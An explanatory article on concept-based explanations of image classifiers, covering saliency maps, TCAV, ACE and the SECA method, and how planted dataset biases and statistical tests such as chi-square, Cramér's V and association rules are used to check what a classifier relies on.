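# Concept-Based Explanations of Image Classifiers and Their Testing Against Planted Dataset Biases

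## What are these explanations, and why are they tested with planted biases?

Concept-based explanations are methods for finding out what a trained image classifier relies on and stating it in terms a person would use, such as "wheel", "orange stripe" or "long hair". An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as ambulance or van. Engineers train it on thousands of labelled photographs, and the training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the program's answers mostly match the labels. The engineers never write a rule for recognising an ambulance, and they cannot simply read one off the numbers afterwards. A classifier can therefore be right almost all the time without its builders knowing which parts of the pictures its answers depend on.

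The output is little help. For an image $x$ the network computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$, and its answer is the class with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)$$

If a network gives an image a score of 0.9 for ambulance and 0.1 for van, the scores show what it answered and roughly how decisively, but not whether the flashing light, the stripe or the hospital car park in the background produced the gap.

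### Saliency maps and SmoothGrad

Many explanations begin with a saliency map, which is a map of one image that scores how much each pixel influenced the classifier's prediction. Software usually draws it as a heatmap, and the areas with high scores are the salient regions. The simplest recipe takes the derivative (the gradient) of the class score with respect to every pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

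Each entry measures how fast the score for class $c$ would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. Pixels with large derivatives count as important.

Maps made this way are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over parts of the picture that seem to have nothing to do with the class. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected the derivative itself. They moved an image along a path so short that its two ends looked identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives at a single pixel swung sharply from one step to the next. A value that unstable, they reasoned, is worth less than its average over the neighbourhood. Their method, also called SmoothGrad, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

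$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Fluctuations that depend on the exact pixel values tend to cancel out, while patterns that persist across copies remain in the map. On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range gave the best-looking results. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the maps.

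Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, built a method called SECA (Semantic Concept Extraction and Analysis) on top of SmoothGrad. People name the salient regions, and statistics link the names to the predictions. They averaged over only 10 noisy copies of each image, with $\sigma$ set to 5, which would be about 2 per cent noise on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Their maps were probably rougher than the best SmoothGrad can produce, though people naming regions can ignore stray specks.

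The smoothed map describes something slightly different from the network in use, whether or not the derivatives keep their signs. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps on ImageNet by discarding the signs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one push the derivative in opposite directions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a slightly blurred version of the classifier, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. Gradients can also miss important features where the score has levelled off. If two flashing lights already push the ambulance score to its ceiling, dimming one of them slightly changes nothing, so the lights may stay dark on the map even though the prediction depends on them.

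It is also unclear whether the speckle is meaningless noise. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to a network's decision. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves the question open, though it still uses SmoothGrad to clean up its maps.

### What a heatmap leaves open

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "ambulance", and a perfectly accurate heatmap highlights an orange cross on the vehicle's side. Balayn and colleagues point out that several hypotheses still fit. The network may respond to crosses of any colour, to orange crosses in particular, to the side panel under the cross, or merely to the colour orange, which is common on ambulances. All of these would produce about the same heatmap, but they would lead to quite different mistakes. For example, a network that responds to orange alone will sooner or later label an orange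 delivery van as an ambulance.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the same gap with an image of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. Their map highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the classifier relied on the colour or the shape of these marks. They add that such maps almost always highlight the head or upper body, whichever bird is in the picture. A viewer who uses general knowledge of birds to guess which feature mattered may well guess wrong.

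A heatmap is also a local explanation, meaning it explains one prediction on one image. The owner of a classifier usually wants a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across a whole class or dataset. One could look through a few hundred heatmaps and keep a mental tally of crosses, stripes and lights, but that is slow, and two people will tally differently. SECA records the tally explicitly, in words, and then analyses it.

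People use global explanations for validation and exploration. In validation, an auditor tests a hypothesis, such as whether the model recognises ambulances by the cross and the flashing light or by the blue sky behind them. In exploration, a developer has no hypothesis and wants to find out what the model relies on. Balayn and colleagues argue that earlier tools each served only one of these purposes. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, 2018) measures a classifier's sensitivity to a concept that the user supplies through example images, so the user must already have the concept in mind. ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations, 2019) automatically clusters image segments into visual concepts but doesn't name them, so someone has to work out what a cluster of greyish patches, for example, has in common. The distinction matters for testing because it is much easier to confirm a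 suspected bias than to find one without knowing what to look for.

### Concepts, dataset biases and shortcuts

In this line of work, a concept is something visible that a person can name, such as an object, a part, a colour, or a pair like "black hair". The presence of wheels, for example, may help to explain why a network classified an image as a vehicle. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a function that assigns every input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees. SECA uses only 0 and 1, which makes it easy to combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT in queries such as "orange stripe AND light AND NOT chassis".

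A dataset bias is a link in the data between a feature and a class that is not part of what the class means. It need not involve unfairness. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", although a cow on a beach is still a cow. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call such links spurious correlations and separate two origins. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird images. What counts as a bias also depends on the task. If the aim were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be the proper evidence and the bird's plumage would be spurious. A feature can be spurious even if it accompanies a class in every image.

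A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a bias in the data instead of the features that define the class. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when they moved the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position rather than shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same layout, however many, would not have shown which rule the network had learned.

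In practice, developers normally test a network on a held-out part of its dataset, which contains the same biases as the part used for training. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that accuracy can therefore stay high throughout model selection and evaluation, and drop only after deployment, when the bias weakens or disappears. Networks tend to rely on whichever cue is easiest to learn, and a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs is easier to learn than the horse itself. Explanations are attractive because they might reveal that a network relies on the tag before it is deployed.

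Explanations can do this only if they have fidelity, meaning that they correctly describe what the classifier relies on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, defines fidelity in much the same way and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is agreement with human expectations. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) notes that many evaluations use the term more narrowly, for how well an explanation reproduces the model's output. Two explanations can match the output equally well and still give conflicting accounts of how the model arrived at it.

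### The missing answer key

Fully measuring an explanation's fidelity requires knowing which features the classifier relies on, which nobody knows. If a list of those features existed, the explanation would be unnecessary. Without such a list, Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye in 2017, checking whether the highlights landed on the object.

Judging explanations by eye favours plausible ones, and it fails in the cases that matter most. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical tumour detector trained on X-rays that have a small cross at the bottom whenever a tumour is present. The network learns to detect the cross, so a correct saliency map highlights it, but a user who expects to see a tumour rates the map poorly. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a heatmap may look odd because a bad model is correctly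 explained or because a good model is badly explained. It may look sensible because both model and explanation are sound, or because both are faulty and the faults happen to hide each other. Judging by appearance leads to the right conclusion only when both are sound.

Automatic scores don't depend on human expectations, but they can reward uninformative maps. Average Drop, a common score, keeps the part of the image that the map highlights, suppresses the rest and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried a map that assigns 0.5 to every pixel except two, regardless of the image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four different networks, Average Drop rated it about as highly as genuine methods, and so did a composite score designed to catch this kind of failure. Two other scores rejected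 it, but that didn't show whether they also tracked correctness. To test this, the researchers made pictures with a known answer. They pasted coloured circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, drawing the scenes for every class from the same pool so that the background gave no clue to the class. Networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy on these pictures, so they must have been relying on the shapes, and any map that highlighted the background was wrong to do so.

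Researchers commonly test explanations on data that comes with a reference explanation, which they either build into the data or have annotators draw. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations. Tests of this kind formed the largest group, with 119 references. The second-largest group, with 75, contained tests that alter parts of the input and measure how the prediction changes.

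Pasted shapes differ greatly from photographs of people and vehicles, however, and a method that names concepts needs pictures that contain many of them. Balayn and colleagues therefore kept the real photographs and planted a bias in them, for instance by adding time stamps to the images of one class. With a planted bias, researchers know one feature that the classifier may use, but not all of them, and they still need to check that it uses that one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "ground truth", which can be the features that determine the labels in the data or the features that the model uses. A researcher who plants a bias directly controls only the data, so an explanation is at fault for missing the bias only if the classifier has learned it.

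If the classifier has learned the planted feature, an explanation that includes this feature among its leading concepts has achieved recovery, meaning that it has identified a dependence the researchers knew was there. Recovery cannot show that the explanation is complete, because the classifier may also depend on features that nobody planted. Balayn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments.

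## How do highlighted regions become a table of named concepts?

An explanation can recover a planted bias only if it describes the bias in some form. When a heatmap highlights a patch in the corner of a photograph, somebody has to label that patch "yellow time stamp", and do so consistently enough across hundreds of images that the stamps can be counted. In SECA, people name the concepts, and a concept table holds the results, with one row per image and one column per concept. Balayn and colleagues designed SECA as an answer to TCAV and ACE, which obtain their concepts in quite different ways.

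### TCAV: a concept is a set of example images

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by supplying pictures of it. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the user collects a few dozen photographs of striped things and some random photographs. Each layer $l$ of the network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its activations $f_l(x)$. A linear classifier then learns to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

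The next step is a derivative, much like the one behind a saliency map, but taken along the concept's direction instead of along a pixel:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns the activations of layer $l$ into the score for class $k$. A positive value means that pushing this image's activations slightly towards "striped" would raise its zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images $X_k$ for which that happens:

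$$\text{TCAV}(C, k, l) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\right]$$

The term inside the sum is 1 for an image with a positive derivative and 0 otherwise, so a score of 0.9 means that nine in ten zebra photographs have a positive derivative. The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes, so it doesn't mean that stripes account for 90 per cent of the decision.

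Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The vector captures whatever the examples share, including features the user didn't intend. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the examples contained suits and ties. A user who wants to test for crosses on ambulances would need examples of crosses without the white panels they are usually painted on. Balayn and colleagues say each concept requires 50 to 150 example images, although Kim and colleagues used only 30 in some experiments. Clean examples are harder to find for a combination, such as a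 cross sign without any sky behind it.

### ACE: a concept is a cluster of fragments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for examples. Its method, ACE, starts with 50 images of one class. Segmentation software divides each image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that textures, parts and whole objects can each appear as a single segment. This produces about 7,250 segments per class. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size and records its activations in a late layer, where segments that look alike to a person tend to lie close together.

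The K-means algorithm then sorts the fragments into 25 clusters so that each fragment lies near the centre of its cluster. ACE keeps the 40 fragments nearest each centre and discards clusters that are very small or that come from only a few photographs. Finally, it computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's fragments as the example images.

The clusters are mostly coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd fragment out of six 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less on what to call the clusters. When asked to describe a cluster in one word, on average 56 per cent of participants gave the most common word or a synonym of it. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Ghorbani and colleagues count this as consistent meaning, which is fair for a casual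 description, but a developer who has to change a dataset needs a more precise name, since removing people and hiding faces are different changes.

Balayn and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a set of patches shows grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark stomach. The concept could be the colour grey or the body of a shark, and the output doesn't show which. ACE can also split what a person would call one thing into several concepts. In one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts.

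Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* that fragments close together in a network's activations do not necessarily form a concept that means anything to people. In their system, a person marks patches as showing or not showing a chosen concept, and a small auxiliary network learns from these labels. This produces a named concept, but each new concept needs its own round of labelling.

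### Boxing and naming the salient regions

SECA starts from a random sample of the dataset, 300 images per task in its main tests. The classifier predicts a class for each image, and SmoothGrad produces a saliency map for the prediction. People then describe only the salient regions, because describing whole images would cost more and fill the table with things that don't affect the classifier's predictions. But a feature that the map doesn't highlight never reaches the table, however important it is.

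Much of the detail comes from Soilis (2020), *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, a master's thesis on an earlier version of the method. The thesis gives the SmoothGrad noise level as 5 per cent, so the σ of 5 in the later paper is probably a percentage rather than a pixel value. Smilkov and colleagues needed more noise than that for their best-looking maps.

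The annotator sees the photograph beside a copy with the heatmap laid over it at 50 per cent opacity. Both are necessary because the overlay can hide an object's true colour. For each salient region, the annotator:

- draws a box around it;
- types one word for what it shows, the type, such as "cross";
- types one or more words for its properties, the attributes, such as "blue".

Suppose one sampled photograph shows an ambulance with a blue cross on the back and an orange stripe along the side, and the heatmap is bright on both. A careful annotator would draw two boxes and enter "cross: blue" and "stripe: orange". The wheels, the road and the driver are also visible but dark on the heatmap, so the annotator would not label them.

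Soilis hid the predicted class from annotators so that they would not look for features that fit it. Annotators typed their own words because a menu would have steered them towards the listed concepts and needed rewriting for every dataset. Ten people tried the task on 20 pedestrian photographs. They found the instructions clear but had trouble finding the right words, especially for attributes, and suggested that the tool recommend some.

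That difficulty may be partly unavoidable. The survey instructions in *FaCT* (2025), which introduces another concept-based method, include an example of a concept that is easy to see but hard to put into a word. In SECA, annotators must name at least one region before they can submit an image. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), by contrast, five annotators saw highlighted regions from many bird photographs at once, grouped them as they saw fit and could leave confusing ones unnamed, which the explanation then listed as "other". This probably produces fewer forced guesses, and comparing images helps people notice what a set of regions has in common. But each annotator has to deal with the whole collection, whereas SECA's task is easy to divide among strangers.

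How much of the photograph to show is another judgement call. Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, hid everything outside the highlighted region, because people who can see a whole football pitch tend to write "soccer field" when only the grass is highlighted. In their game, 210 participants guessed the class from the visible part and then named the features that revealed it. The guessing also distorted some labels, and for one photograph of a church, a region that was mostly sky was labelled "steeple" and "cross". SECA leaves the context visible, which makes small regions easier to recognise but relies on the annotator to ignore the rest.

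Balayn and colleagues tried a segmentation program instead of people, but it outlined an entire ambulance as one object and labeled it a bus. It could not have separated the stripe from the light. Later methods do automate the naming.

### Merging the words

Free typing produces a mess of spellings, plurals and synonyms. If one worker writes "stripe" and another "Stripes", the table would have two half-empty columns for the same thing. SECA first corrects spelling, removes stray spaces and converts everything to lower case. Then it replaces each term $w$ with a word embedding $e(w)$, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text in such a way that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. K-means, the algorithm that ACE applies to image fragments, sorts these embeddings into $k$ clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ with centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ by trying to minimise the total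 squared distance:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{w \in C_j} \lVert e(w) - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Each cluster takes its name from the term nearest its centre. A phrase such as "front light" maps to the combined clusters for "front" and "light".

Too few clusters put different things in the same column, and too many leave synonyms in separate columns. Balayn and colleagues chose the number of clusters, $k$, using the silhouette score, which compares a term's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster and is negative when the term seems to be in the wrong one. They used 125 clusters for the crowd study.

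Most of the resulting clusters made sense, such as "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach". But the embeddings don't take the photograph into account, so a lobster's antenna was grouped with words for network infrastructure. "Hand", "fingers" and "thumb" were merged, which matters only if someone needs to know which of them the classifier uses. Clustering can also fail to merge similar terms. Bianchi and colleagues used a newer embedding model and still got separate labels for "cross" and "crucifix".

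Balayn and colleagues expect such mistakes to do little harm, because later statistical tests discard concepts that have no reliable link to a prediction. This works for random errors but not for the antenna, which appears on lobsters and would remain strongly linked to them under a misleading name. A person should therefore read through the clusters before trusting the columns. Soilis had merged synonyms by hand, for example mapping "cap" to "hat", which is slower but would have caught the antenna.

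When several people describe the same image, their terms have to be combined. Soilis proposed keeping a term only if at least half of them used it. Balayn and colleagues wanted variety, and describe a filter that drops workers who spent too little time on an image. A vote removes more bad terms, but it also removes small details that only one worker noticed. Weighted schemes can reduce the labour needed. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that combining ratings with Bayes' rule reached a given accuracy with about a fifth as many ratings, although its raters judged explanations of individual neurons rather than supplying their own words.

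### One ambulance becomes one row

Each merged type gets a column in the table, each attribute gets a column, and so does each pair of the two. The cells hold 1 if an annotator attached the concept to a salient region of the image and 0 otherwise. Here is the ambulance from above (image A) with two more made-up images, an ambulance with a salient orange cross (B) and a van with a salient black wheel (C). Only some of the columns appear:

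| Image | cross | orange | orange-cross | blue-cross | orange-stripe | wheel | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ambulance |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ambulance |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | van |

Image A has a 1 for "cross" and a 1 for "orange" but a 0 for "orange-cross", because its cross is blue and only its stripe is orange. Giving pairs their own columns means the table can distinguish hypotheses that a heatmap leaves open. But if every cross in the sample were orange and nothing else were, the three columns would be identical and the table couldn't distinguish those hypotheses either.

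The last column holds the class that the network predicted, even when the prediction is wrong, because the table is meant to describe the network. If the network mistakes a van for an ambulance, the entry is "ambulance".

Image A contains wheels, so the 0 under "wheel" means only that nobody named a wheel in a salient region. The network may have ignored the wheels, SmoothGrad may have missed them, or the annotator may have overlooked them. The table also omits each region's size, position and brightness on the map. Soilis tried a version in which each cell held the average brightness inside the box, but the published SECA leaves weighted values to future work.

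Each row of the table explains one prediction in words, while each column shows how often a concept appears with each class. The statistical tests and logical rules use the columns.

### Crowd workers against trained annotators

In SECA's main tests, the "trained annotators" were the authors. They agreed on their vocabulary beforehand, which kept the concept names in the table consistent. They also knew which biases they had planted, so hiding the predicted class could not make them neutral. A method meant for wider use has to work with annotators from outside the research team, and Balayn and colleagues checked this by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

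Three workers described each image, in batches of ten images that took 28 minutes on average. They rated the work as moderately difficult, a little over 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Few workers drew boxes around every salient region, but the boxes from all three usually covered them all.

The comparison used the fish task, in which a network distinguishes lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish that anglers like to be photographed with. The researchers ran both sets of labels through the whole method and compared the concepts that were significantly linked to a prediction. Precision is the share of the crowd's concepts that match one of the trained annotators' concepts, and recall is the share of the trained annotators' concepts that the crowd also found. The error column compares the values of Cramér's V, which measures from 0 to 1 how strongly a concept is associated with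 a class.

| Detail of the trained annotators' labels | Precision | Recall | Average error in Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At the finest level, more than half of the crowd's concepts had no counterpart in the trained annotators' list, and well over a third of the trained annotators' concepts seemed to be missing from the crowd's. Balayn and colleagues attribute most of this to differences in vocabulary. A program matched the two lists by comparing word embeddings, and it often missed matches that a person would have made. The trained annotators wrote "shellfish" and "sauce", while the crowd wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". The trained annotators also used the single term "human head", while some workers wrote "boy head", "man head" or "woman head". These terms fell into two clusters,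 one of which looked irrelevant.

This is plausible, since even ACE's participants, given tidy clusters, often chose different words. But Balayn and colleagues give examples and no rescored figures, so how much of the gap comes from wording remains their judgement. The coarse row doesn't settle how much either, because they coarsened only the trained annotators' labels. The crowd's terms stayed as detailed as before, each with a weaker link to its class, which is also why the error in Cramér's V rises to 0.40.

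The crowd did miss lemon and corn, and the researchers suspect that small items behind the main object were easy to overlook. But the crowd identified all the main background concepts: water for the sharks, plates for the lobsters, and grass, trees and human body parts for the tench. For someone looking for a large bias, identifying these matters more than missing a few small items.

Crowd workers were sometimes more specific than the trained annotators. They distinguished caudal fins (on the tail) from dorsal fins (on the back), where the trained annotators had only "fin", and they named species of fish, including carp, muskellunge and tench. These names weren't always correct, since a muskellunge is a kind of pike and the photographs came from the tench class. The trained annotators also got species wrong, and a sample annotation in Soilis's thesis calls the body of a tench "trout body".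 A wrong name still makes a usable column if it is used consistently and somebody looks at the pictures before acting on it. Inconsistent names do more damage because they split one concept across several columns.

### How detailed should the names be?

Balayn and colleagues also relabelled the fish images at three levels of detail. For this they used a network they had trained further on only these three classes, so that it would rely on the backgrounds.

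With coarse labels, every part of a lobster is "lobster" and everything other than the animal is "background". The strongest concepts were then lobster (Cramér's V of 0.95), tench (0.92) and shark (0.83), and "green background" scored 0.78. These results are correct but nearly useless to a developer, who can see that the network uses both the animals and their surroundings, but not whether the surroundings are water, which might be acceptable for a shark, or a dinner plate. The results also don't show which photographs to add.

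Medium labels separate the animal into parts and the background into broad groups such as food or nature. With these labels, the list includes lobster claw (0.85), blue water (0.75), beige human body parts (0.63) and food (0.46). A developer can act on that, for instance by collecting pictures of tench that nobody is holding and lobsters that aren't served as food. Fine labels also show that the face is the human part most closely tied to the tench, and that the shirt is the most closely tied piece of clothing. Balayn and colleagues consider medium detail enough for checking a model in general and recommend fine detail for repairing a dataset. The level of detail in the colour names didn't affect the conclusions, perhaps because people use only a few colour words.

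Naming an object's parts separately can push the object down the ranking. At medium detail, no single part of the shark scored much above 0.65, so a reader would see blue water first in the list and might conclude that the network mostly ignores the shark. When the researchers joined the shark parts with OR, so that any one of them counted, the score rose to 0.83, above the 0.74 of the background concepts. They therefore suggest labelling finely and merging columns afterwards, because splitting a coarse label requires going back to the images.

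## How do statistical tests and logical rules turn the table into an explanation?

SECA's last step compares each concept's column in the table with the column of predicted classes. It returns a list of concepts, each with a class and a number for how strongly the two are linked. Balayn and colleagues obtain these numbers from statistical tests, association rules and decision trees.

### Chi-square and Cramér's V

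In an invented example, a network classifies a sample of 300 pedestrian photographs, 150 as male and 150 as female. Annotators name "hour" in a salient region of 140 male images and 5 female ones. The example resembles an experiment in which Balayn and colleagues stamped a date on the photographs of one gender and a date with a time on those of the other.

If the word had nothing to do with the predictions, the 145 images with "hour" would split about evenly between the classes. The expected counts, in brackets, follow from the row and column totals:

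| | Predicted male | Predicted female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hour" named | 140 (72.5) | 5 (72.5) | 145 |
| "hour" not named | 10 (77.5) | 145 (77.5) | 155 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps between the observed counts $O_{ij}$ and the expected counts $E_{ij}$, each divided by the expected count:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(O_{ij} - E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{R_i C_j}{n}$$

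Here $R_i$ and $C_j$ are the row and column totals and $n$ is the number of images. Every cell is off by 67.5, which gives

$$\chi^2 = 2 \cdot \frac{67.5^2}{72.5} + 2 \cdot \frac{67.5^2}{77.5} \approx 243$$

The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if the concept and the prediction are unrelated. SECA keeps a concept if $p$ is below 0.05, which means a chi-square above 3.84 with two classes or above 5.99 with three. For "hour", $p$ is around $10^{-54}$.

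A large chi-square does not by itself mean a strong link, because the statistic grows in proportion to the number of images. SECA therefore ranks the surviving concepts by Cramér's V, which divides the sample size out again:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\, k-1)}}$$

Here $r$ and $k$ are the numbers of rows and columns. A concept that is either present or absent gives the table two rows, so the minimum is 1. V for "hour" is therefore $\sqrt{243/300} \approx 0.90$.

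With 300 images, even fairly weak associations can pass the test. A concept named in 84 male and 66 female images passes with a chi-square of 4.3, although its V is only 0.12. Balayn and colleagues list only concepts with a V of at least 0.2, because the doubtful ones fell below that. When they compared the concepts from smaller samples with those from a separate set of 400 images, most of the mismatches also had a V under 0.2.

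V has no sign, so someone has to check the counts to see which class a concept goes with. V would still be 0.90 if the 140 images with "hour" were the female ones. The direction is easy to mix up. In the published experiment, the set-up puts the times on the photographs of men, but the results tie "hour" and "minute" to the female class, and the reported V of 0.93 fits either version.

V also measures only how strongly a concept separates the classes, not how often it appears in the regions the saliency maps highlight. In the original pedestrian photographs, annotators named grey in 59 per cent of the female images and 68 per cent of the male ones. On 300 images split evenly between the classes, that would give a V of about 0.09, too low to pass the test, although grey appears in the salient regions of most images. SECA therefore also counts how often each concept occurs in each class. Readers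 who skip these counts will miss anything the network relies on for both classes.

### Adding NOT and AND

For each concept that passes, SECA adds a NOT column with the zeros and ones swapped. It also adds AND columns for pairs, then tests the new columns the same way.

A NOT column adds no information on its own, because swapping zeros and ones only swaps the two rows of the count table and leaves chi-square and V unchanged. This is why "hour" and "NOT hour" share first place in Balayn and colleagues' results. NOT becomes useful in a pair such as "stripe AND NOT light", which no single column expresses.

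An AND column can score well just because one of its concepts does. For the fish network that relied on backgrounds, "tench body" had a V of 0.90, "face" had 0.65 and "face AND tench body" had 0.67. The pair scored only slightly higher than the face and much lower than the tench body, so it was a worse predictor than the tench body alone. Before claiming that a combination matters, an analyst should check that it scores higher than its best member. SECA's ranked list leaves that check to the reader. SECA also forms pairs only from concepts that passed the test individually, so at this step it can miss concepts that are informative only together.

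A user with a hypothesis can skip the search and enter a combination. Soilis gives the example of testing whether a model associates the male class with a white bag when long hair is absent. SECA builds only the column for that combination and tests it.

### Association rules and the ceiling on lift

Longer combinations come from association rule mining, a technique best known for finding products that shoppers buy together. A rule has the form $A \Rightarrow c$, where $A$ is a set of concepts and $c$ is a predicted class. Three numbers describe it:

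$$\text{support} = P(A \text{ and } c), \qquad \text{confidence} = P(c \mid A), \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{P(c \mid A)}{P(c)}$$

For the rule "hour, therefore male", the support is 140/300, or 0.47, because 140 of the 300 images have "hour" and were classified as male. The confidence is 140/145, or 0.97, because 140 of the 145 images with "hour" were classified as male. Dividing the confidence by the overall share of male predictions, 0.5, gives a lift of 1.93, so a prediction of "male" is almost twice as common among images with "hour" as among all images.

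Checking every combination would take too long, since 78 concepts already form 76,076 triples. The Apriori algorithm uses the fact that a combination can't appear in more images than its rarest member. It finds the single concepts that reach a minimum support, joins them into pairs, drops the pairs below that minimum, and builds triples only from the remaining pairs. Balayn and colleagues restrict the output to rules with concepts on the left and a class on the right, and rank them by lift.

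Confidence cannot exceed 1, so lift cannot exceed $1/P(c)$. This limit is 2 when a network predicts two classes equally often and 3 when it predicts three equally often. Balayn and colleagues report lifts between 1.1 and 1.8 for a gender classifier whose training photographs showed men from the front and women from behind. If predictions are evenly split, a lift of 1.8 means that 90 per cent of the images matching the rule got the prediction named in the rule. A lift of 1.1 means 55 per cent did, barely more than the 50 per cent among all images.

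The leading rule for women in that experiment was "long AND gray AND black". These words could describe different objects, such as long black hair and a gray road. The next rule, "long-hair AND black-hair", is easier to act on because it pairs each adjective with a noun.

Lift ignores how many images a rule covers, whereas V takes this into account. The table below adds two more invented concepts to the same 300 images:

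| Concept | Male images | Female images | p-value | Cramér's V | Lift for its main class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hour | 140 | 5 | about $10^{-54}$ | 0.90 | 1.93 |
| umbrella | 0 | 10 | 0.0013 | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| bag | 30 | 48 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 1.23 |

The umbrella ranks first by lift, with the highest possible score, although it appears in only ten images. Its V is below the 0.2 cut-off. Requiring a minimum support excludes rules based on so few images, but it can also exclude correct ones. In the fish task, the rule with the highest lift combined a tench's head, body and fin, and Balayn and colleagues found it only when they lowered the minimum below 0.2. If a third of the 300 predictions were tench, a support of 0.2 would require annotators to name all three parts in 60 of about 100 tench images.

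### Mining the network instead of the table

The same technique works without any words. *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, a 2023 conference paper by Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, mines rules from filters, the units of an image network that each respond to a visual pattern wherever it occurs. The method cuts patches out of the highlighted regions of each image and lists the most active filters in each patch, together with the predicted class. A rule might read "filters 92, 274 and 288, therefore Siberian husky". The method uses the Eclat algorithm, which is faster than Apriori, and scores each rule by support times confidence.

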